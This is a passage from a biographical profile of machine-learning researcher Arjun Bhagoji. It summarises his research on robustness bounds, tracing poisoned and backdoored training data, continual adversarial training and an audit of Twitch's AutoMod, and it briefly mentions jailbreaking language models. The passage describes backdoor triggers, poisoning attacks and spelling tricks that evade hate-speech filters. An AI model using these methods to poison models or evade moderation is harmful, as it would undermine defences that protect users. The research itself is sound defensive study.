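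The shortcut seems to lose little at small budgets. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, the group found 3 million triples and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the bound. They also calculated an upper limit on the optimum by showing that a large set of pictures exists in which no two conflict, so a single classifier could get all of them right. The upper and lower limits are nearly equal at small budgets, but the upper limit rises sharply from a budget of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, so the true optimum is uncertain beyond those budgets.

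Dai and colleagues also compare the bounds with networks that other researchers had proved to be robust. The best such network for CIFAR-10 had an error of 60% at a budget of 1 and 80% at a budget of 2, while the optimal error is zero at both budgets. The proofs give a worst case, so the actual errors may be lower, but the gap is still very large.

The gap should be read with the same caution as in 2019, because the optimum again allows for classifiers that memorise the training pictures. When the bound is zero, a program that copies the label of the nearest training picture would withstand every attack on the training set, but it would recognise new photographs poorly. The classes in CIFAR-10 are easily far enough apart for this, since the average picture is 8 to 11 units from its nearest neighbour in another class, depending on its own class.

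Other researchers reached parts of this theory independently. Dai and colleagues credit Yang and colleagues with separately introducing conflict graphs in 2020 for use in a defence. They also credit concurrent work by García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, which covers continuous distributions as well as finite datasets and contains the same three-point example.

A later paper by one of that group, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025), extends the results to any number of classes and any convex loss, including cross-entropy, as well as to attackers whose penalty grows with the size of the change. For cross-entropy and a fixed budget, the constraints are the same as in the hypergraph, and the quantity to minimise is again the average of −ln q. In the triangle, the lowest loss is ln 2 (0.69) when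 only pairs can meet and ln 3 (1.10) when all three can. García Trillos and García Trillos describe earlier theory of this kind as restricted to the error rate, which overlooks the two-class cross-entropy bound of 2021.

### Tracing poisoned training data

With Zhao's group, Bhagoji returned to data poisoning, studying what a company can do after an attack succeeds. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for tracing one misclassified input back to the training examples responsible. If the company has kept records of where its data came from, it can use those examples to identify the supplier or the breached server. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2022.

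Testing the examples one at a time would not work well, because a poisoning attack usually depends on many examples acting together. The method instead removes innocent examples in bulk:

1. For each training example, calculate how the last layer of the network would change if the network had to forget that example. "Forgetting" means giving every label the same probability.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters, so that those with similar effects end up together.
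3. Take one cluster and briefly retrain the network to forget it, while keeping the correct answers for everything else.
4. Submit the misclassified input again. If the network is at least as confident in the wrong label as before, the attack did not need that cluster, so mark it as innocent and set it aside.
5. Split the remaining examples again, and continue until no further cluster can be set aside. What is left is the suspected poison.

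The group tested six attacks. In three, the attacker also mislabels the poisoned examples, while in the other three the labels stay correct, which makes the poison harder to spot by eye. Some attacks plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's label to any picture containing a trigger such as a yellow square. Others target one input. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged. Each row averages results over 1,000 misclassified inputs.

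| Attack | Data | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNet | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan | Faces (VGGFace) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical backdoor | Faces (Wenger) | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| WitchBrew | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
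| WitchBrew | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | Malware (EMBER) | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

Precision matters most if the result might lead to an accusation. In the first row, about 5,000 of the 50,000 training pictures were poisoned, so the method would find about 4,945 of them and wrongly flag about 25 clean ones. Influence functions, an older technique, estimate the effect of each example separately. They scored below 69% on both measures for the same attack, and on ImageNet they were still running after 15 days.

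The physical backdoor comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Wenger, Bhagoji and others, who showed that everyday objects such as eyeglasses can act as triggers in face recognition. The traceback missed 2.9% of the poisoned examples in this attack, but those examples contributed little to its success. When Shan and colleagues removed them and ran the attack again, its success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned examples at random.

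They also tried four ways for an attacker to evade the traceback, and the most effective lowered precision and recall by less than 4%. The method needs the complete training set and the exact input that caused the error, and it assumes that the attacker controls no more than half of the data. A federated-learning server cannot use the method because it has no access to the participants' data.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) filled that gap in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* with a method that uses participants' stored updates to trace an attack back to them. In the paper's 2024 preprint, they report that the Chicago method performs worse when the training data is unbalanced, even in the ordinary setting it was built for. This is a practical weakness because data collected outside the laboratory is rarely balanced.

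Bhagoji also worked with Wenxin Ding, Zheng and Zhao on how to replace a deployed model once attackers have learned to fool it. Their 2024 paper on model versioning describes how to produce a series of models so that adversarial examples made for one version are less likely to work on the next.

### Networks and online platforms

With Feamster, Bhagoji applied machine learning to internet traffic. *LEAF* (2023) deals with drift, in which a model trained on old data becomes less accurate as conditions in a cellular network change. Other papers cover detecting internet censorship automatically and using diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, to produce artificial traffic that follows real network protocols.

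In October 2022 he and Wenger submitted a comment to the US Federal Trade Commission, which was gathering views on possible rules for commercial surveillance and data security.

His largest project on public policy was a study of how online platforms say they moderate content. A US law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post and for removing material in good faith. Platforms therefore write most of their own rules. Copyright is the main exception, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act sets out a legal procedure.

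In *Community Guidelines Make this the Best Party on the Internet* (2024), Schaffner, Bhagoji and colleagues compared the written policies of 43 platforms on copyright infringement, harmful speech and misleading content. They started from a ranking of the 200 most popular websites in June 2022 and kept those that host material from users. The closest earlier study covered 14 platforms.

The policies were scattered across many pages of each site, so the group wrote a program to find and collect the relevant passages. Many sites block such programs or load their text only when a person scrolls down. Bhagoji said in *Decoding Content Moderation*, a University of Chicago news article about the study, that building the program took almost six months and that the group had to check much of the material by hand.

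They then labelled each passage by its purpose, using a scheme they developed from the texts with advice from legal experts, including Genevieve Lakier of the university's law school. The labels record how a platform finds offending content, what action it takes, how it justifies the policy, and whether the user receives an explanation or can appeal. The public dataset has more than 1,000 pages and tens of thousands of labelled passages.

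Schaffner and colleagues found that platforms rarely define what they intend to moderate and, for some topics, rely heavily on users to report violations. Outside copyright, users rarely have any recourse after a platform acts against them. The contrast with copyright suggests that legal requirements make policies more specific, although comparing three topics cannot rule out other explanations.

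The study covers only what platforms publish, and a clear policy may still be badly enforced. Many companies say they use AI for moderation, but Bhagoji told the university that it is hard to tell which of them do, and therefore hard for outsiders to test how well the systems work. He then began an audit of one platform's moderation tools, which became a study of hate speech on Twitch.

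## IIT Bombay since February 2025

In February 2025, Bhagoji became an assistant professor at IIT Bombay's Centre for Machine Intelligence and Data Science. His January 2026 CV lists ten people he mentors there: two PhD students, four research master's students, two pre-doctoral researchers and two undergraduates. Arpit Agarwal, who also has students at IIT Bombay, says on his *Research Group* page that he and Bhagoji co-advise one of the pre-doctoral researchers, Prarabdh Shukla.

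The CV also lists four grants from these years, worth 14.5 million rupees in total:

| Project | Funder | Rupees | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continually robust machine learning "for everyone" | IIT Bombay seed grant | 5 million | 2026–2031 |
| Fundamental limits on robustness to altered test inputs | Anusandhan National Research Foundation | 2.5 million | 2026–2031 |
| Collaborative machine learning for fraud detection | SBI Foundation Hub | 4.5 million | 2025–2026 |
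| Benchmarking and red-teaming language models on Indian banking data | SBI Foundation Hub | 2.5 million | 2025–2026 |

The grant on fundamental limits continues his work on the optimal robust loss. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

Bhagoji, who studied at IIT Madras, is also an associate research fellow at its Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), according to the centre's profile page, *Arjun Bhagoji*. He does not mention this affiliation in the January CV. Since then he has taught a new course and co-written a paper on the misuse of language models.

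### Research goals

In an undated research statement from his Chicago years, Bhagoji argued that developers should treat long-term robustness as a key property of a system from the start. He considered existing methods for building robust models too resource-intensive, too weak against new threats, or both. He planned to guide training with the limits he had calculated, and to build systems that could respond to new vulnerabilities during their lifetime.

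Another goal was to help people who have little data, for example in healthcare and cybersecurity. He wrote that current models need so much data that the most powerful organisations have most of the say in how the technology develops. He also wanted to look for weaknesses in generative models and to audit the automated tools that platforms use to regulate speech.

He has since worked mostly on adapting to new attacks and auditing deployed systems. He published a paper on each in 2025, although work on both papers began in Chicago. In a June 2026 paper, Bhagoji and his co-authors found that people without technical expertise can obtain harmful answers from open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download.

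He has published less on access to data since the move. The main project, *Mycroft* (Sarwar, Tran and colleagues, 2024), predates the move and addresses the problem that useful training data often belongs to private organisations that are unwilling to share it. The workshop version describes a method that lets a developer judge how useful each owner's data would be while the owners share only a limited amount. Bhagoji still listed *Mycroft* as a working paper in January 2026. He also co-wrote a 2026 paper on generating artificial network traffic, which can help when real data is scarce.

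### Defences against a changing set of attacks

Adversarial training mainly protects a network against the kind of attack used in training. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures attacked within an L2 budget of 0.5. The network classified 69.7% of test pictures correctly under that attack, but only 2.1% under StAdv, an attack that bends the picture slightly. Bending shifts the picture's edges, which can change many pixel values by far more than the L2 budget allows, so the network had never trained on anything like it.

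The developer could retrain from scratch against both attacks, but this is slow. It is quicker to fine-tune the existing network by briefly training it on the new attack, but fine-tuning on one attack alone does not train the network to keep its resistance to others. Fine-tuning on StAdv raised accuracy under that attack to 54.5%, but accuracy under the original L2 attack fell to 45.5%. When the group then fine-tuned the network on an L∞ attack, its accuracy under StAdv dropped back to 11.2%.

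Dai and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training loss. For each picture, it measures how far an attacker can move the logits, the network's scores for the labels:

training loss = loss under attack + λ × average largest movement of the logits.

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a network with two labels assigns a picture the logits 4 and 1, and the attacker can change them to 2 and 1. The network still picks the right label, but the logits have moved by 2, so with λ = 0.5 the penalty adds 1 to the loss for that picture. Training therefore favours networks whose outputs barely move under attack, even when the attack doesn't change the label.

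The reasoning behind the penalty is that if two attacks can each move the logits only a little from the same starting point, their results cannot be far apart. If one attack moves the logits by at most 0.5 and the other by at most 0.7, the two attacked versions have logits at most 1.2 apart. The network's loss must then be similar under both attacks. The group proves that, with high probability,

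loss under attack A − loss under attack B ≤ M × average(a + b) + D.

Here a and b are the largest distances that the two attacks can move a picture's logits, and M is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the logits move. The average is over a random sample of pictures, and D allows for sampling error. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a sample of 10,000 new pictures, D is about 0.014 at 95% confidence.

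The theorem supports the idea of the penalty but does not guarantee the results. It compares two attacks on the same network, not a network before and after fine-tuning, so it does not prove that fine-tuning preserves earlier robustness. It also applies only to a loss that has a maximum and changes gradually with the logits, which excludes the error rate, because it changes in jumps, and cross-entropy, because it has no maximum.

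In the main experiment, the developer learns of four attacks one after another: L2, StAdv, L∞ and ReColor, which shifts the picture's colours. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that the network classified correctly under the worst of the attacks introduced so far. In the rows with a penalty, the penalty was also used during initial training.

| Attacks used in fine-tuning | After StAdv | After L∞ | After ReColor |
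|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 41.1 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Newest only, with penalty | 55.0 | 36.7 | 19.2 |
| One known attack per batch | 48.1 | 29.0 | 29.4 |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 55.8 | 35.7 | 34.9 |
| Strongest known attack on each picture | 51.3 | 35.2 | 36.0 |

The penalty helped both methods at every stage. By the end, though, using the strongest attack on each picture without the penalty worked slightly better than using one attack per batch with it. But it was slower to update, taking 8.5 hours for the last round compared with 3.4.

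The penalty lengthened the initial training from 8.7 hours to 17.2, so Dai and colleagues' description of its overhead as small is true only of fine-tuning. Over the whole sequence, the reported times total about 27 hours with or without the penalty. Its advantage is that more of the work happens before the network goes into use, so the developer can respond faster when a new attack appears.

Training from scratch on all four attacks, using the strongest attack on each picture, reached 37.4% but took 61 hours. The group also tested CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and ImageNette, which has larger photographs in ten classes. On both datasets, training from scratch did better than fine-tuning, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not beat the alternatives in every setting.

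The penalty also gave some protection against attacks that the network had not yet been trained on. After initial training on the L2 attack alone, accuracy under StAdv was 48.2% with the penalty and 2.1% without it. In a harder test with a weaker penalty, the group counted a picture as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all twelve attacks. The penalty raised the score from 0.1% to 5.9%, so such a network would still depend heavily on later updates.

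To make those updates, the developer must know that a new attack exists and be able to reproduce it for training. This is possible when the attack has been published, but an attacker who finds a new method may keep it secret. Dai and colleagues suggest that developers would need a monitoring system to detect such attacks and recreate them.

### An audit of Twitch's chat filter

Twitch is a live-streaming site where viewers comment in a chat beside the video. Its AutoMod tool uses machine learning to hold back unwanted messages, and each streamer chooses which categories to filter and how strictly. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AutoMod handles hate speech. The paper appeared at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics as a Senior Area Chairs' Highlight. According to KIAC, an AI centre at the Indian Institute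 of Science, this distinction goes to the top 3% of accepted papers.

The group started from the 43 platforms in Bhagoji's earlier study of moderation policies. They needed one where they could post hateful messages without exposing the public to them, and chose Twitch partly because it also reports why it blocked a message. On channels that only the researchers could see, one automated account sent messages, another recorded what a viewer would see, and a third collected AutoMod's reports on blocked messages.

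They took more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets and set the filters for discrimination and slurs to their strictest level. Between December 2024 and January 2025 they sent about 300,000 messages, including repeats for different tests.

| Dataset | Hateful messages let through | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC (real comments) | 81% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to fool hate-speech classifiers) | 59% | 41% |
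| ToxiGen (artificial, mostly implicit hate) | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (real comments) | 94% | 3% |
| Overall | 78% | 16% |

Implicit hate relies on stereotypes and insinuation instead of slurs, and AutoMod missed almost all of it. To check whether slurs made the difference, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had let through and replaced group names with slurs for those groups. AutoMod then blocked all 110 messages.

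Small changes to spelling or spacing, which a human reader would see through, also often defeated the filter. Some types of change cut the share of offensive phrases it caught from 100% to 4%, although it still recognised most variants of a few very common slurs. These altered messages are the text equivalent of adversarial examples.

AutoMod also blocked harmless messages that contained sensitive words. Twitch's guidelines allow such words in an empowering sense if the intent is clear. The group picked 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had a language model, GPT-4o, write educational or empowering sentences around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. The abstract gives 89.5% as the upper figure, which understates the result. The group chose these phrases to provoke mistakes, so the 16% in the table better shows how AutoMod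 treats a wider range of harmless messages.

Once an AutoMod filter was on, raising it to a stricter level increased the share of hateful messages it caught by only about one percentage point, so a stricter setting would not solve the problem of missed hate speech. Language models did better than AutoMod when the group gave them Twitch's guidelines without any examples.

The overall figure of 78% depends on the mix of datasets, two of which consist largely of implicit hate while another contains messages designed to fool classifiers, so it does not estimate how much hate speech gets through on Twitch. Real channels may also have human moderators and their own lists of banned words. Twitch appears to remove some slurs before they reach AutoMod, which makes it harder to separate the performance of the two systems. The group tested only English messages and did not test moderation of video or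 sound.

They also sent messages one by one instead of simulating conversations. In their one test of context, AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and blocked the same 35 when the group mixed in 100 harmless ones. They conclude that AutoMod ignores the conversation, but mixing separate comments from a dataset does not create one, and a moderator who considered context might well have made the same decisions.

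Shukla and colleagues told Twitch about their findings before publication.

### Teaching

Bhagoji taught a course for graduate students and advanced undergraduates in autumn 2025. In the description of *Robust Machine Learning*, he divides the failures of machine learning into three kinds:

- **Robustness:** a system fails on unfamiliar inputs or inputs that an attacker has altered.
- **Privacy:** a system leaks private data or its own parameters.
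- **Fairness:** a system works less well for some groups of people than for others.

Robustness took up about eight weeks of the schedule, and the other two topics about two weeks each. The robustness classes covered detecting unusual inputs, data poisoning, adversarial examples and the optimal robust loss, for which the students read his 2021 paper on cross-entropy. Model poisoning came under privacy, in a class on the trade-off between privacy and robustness, which arises because keeping participants' data private also helps attackers to hide.

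In spring 2026 he taught a more advanced course, in which students presented and debated research papers. Some argued for or against accepting a paper at a conference, while another played a researcher from the early 2000s trying to make sense of the results. The schedule for Bhagoji's *DS606* (2026) includes more on language models, with sessions on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) and on training models to behave safely. Other sessions covered models that memorise their training data, methods for making a model forget data, and watermarks.

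### Talks and public positions

In March 2025 Bhagoji gave an invited talk titled "Can AI Systems be Arbiters of Consent?" at a symposium on AI and ethics. That December he gave one of the early-career highlight talks at CODS, a data science conference, on defences against evolving attackers.

He also lists himself as a participant in a December 2025 roundtable on an "AI Safety Commons", part of a conclave at IIT Madras to prepare for the India AI Impact Summit 2026. CeRAI's programme for the *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) describes the proposed commons as an open collection of datasets, benchmarks, tools, best practices and governance protocols, with a focus on the Global South. About 20 people were due to attend the closed session in person, but the programme does not name them. IIT Madras's press release on the conclave (2025) does not mention Bhagoji, and there appears to be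 no public record of what he said.

Bhagoji appears to have made no public statements on catastrophic risks from AI, pausing AI development or AI legislation. His attendance at the roundtable does not show his views on them.
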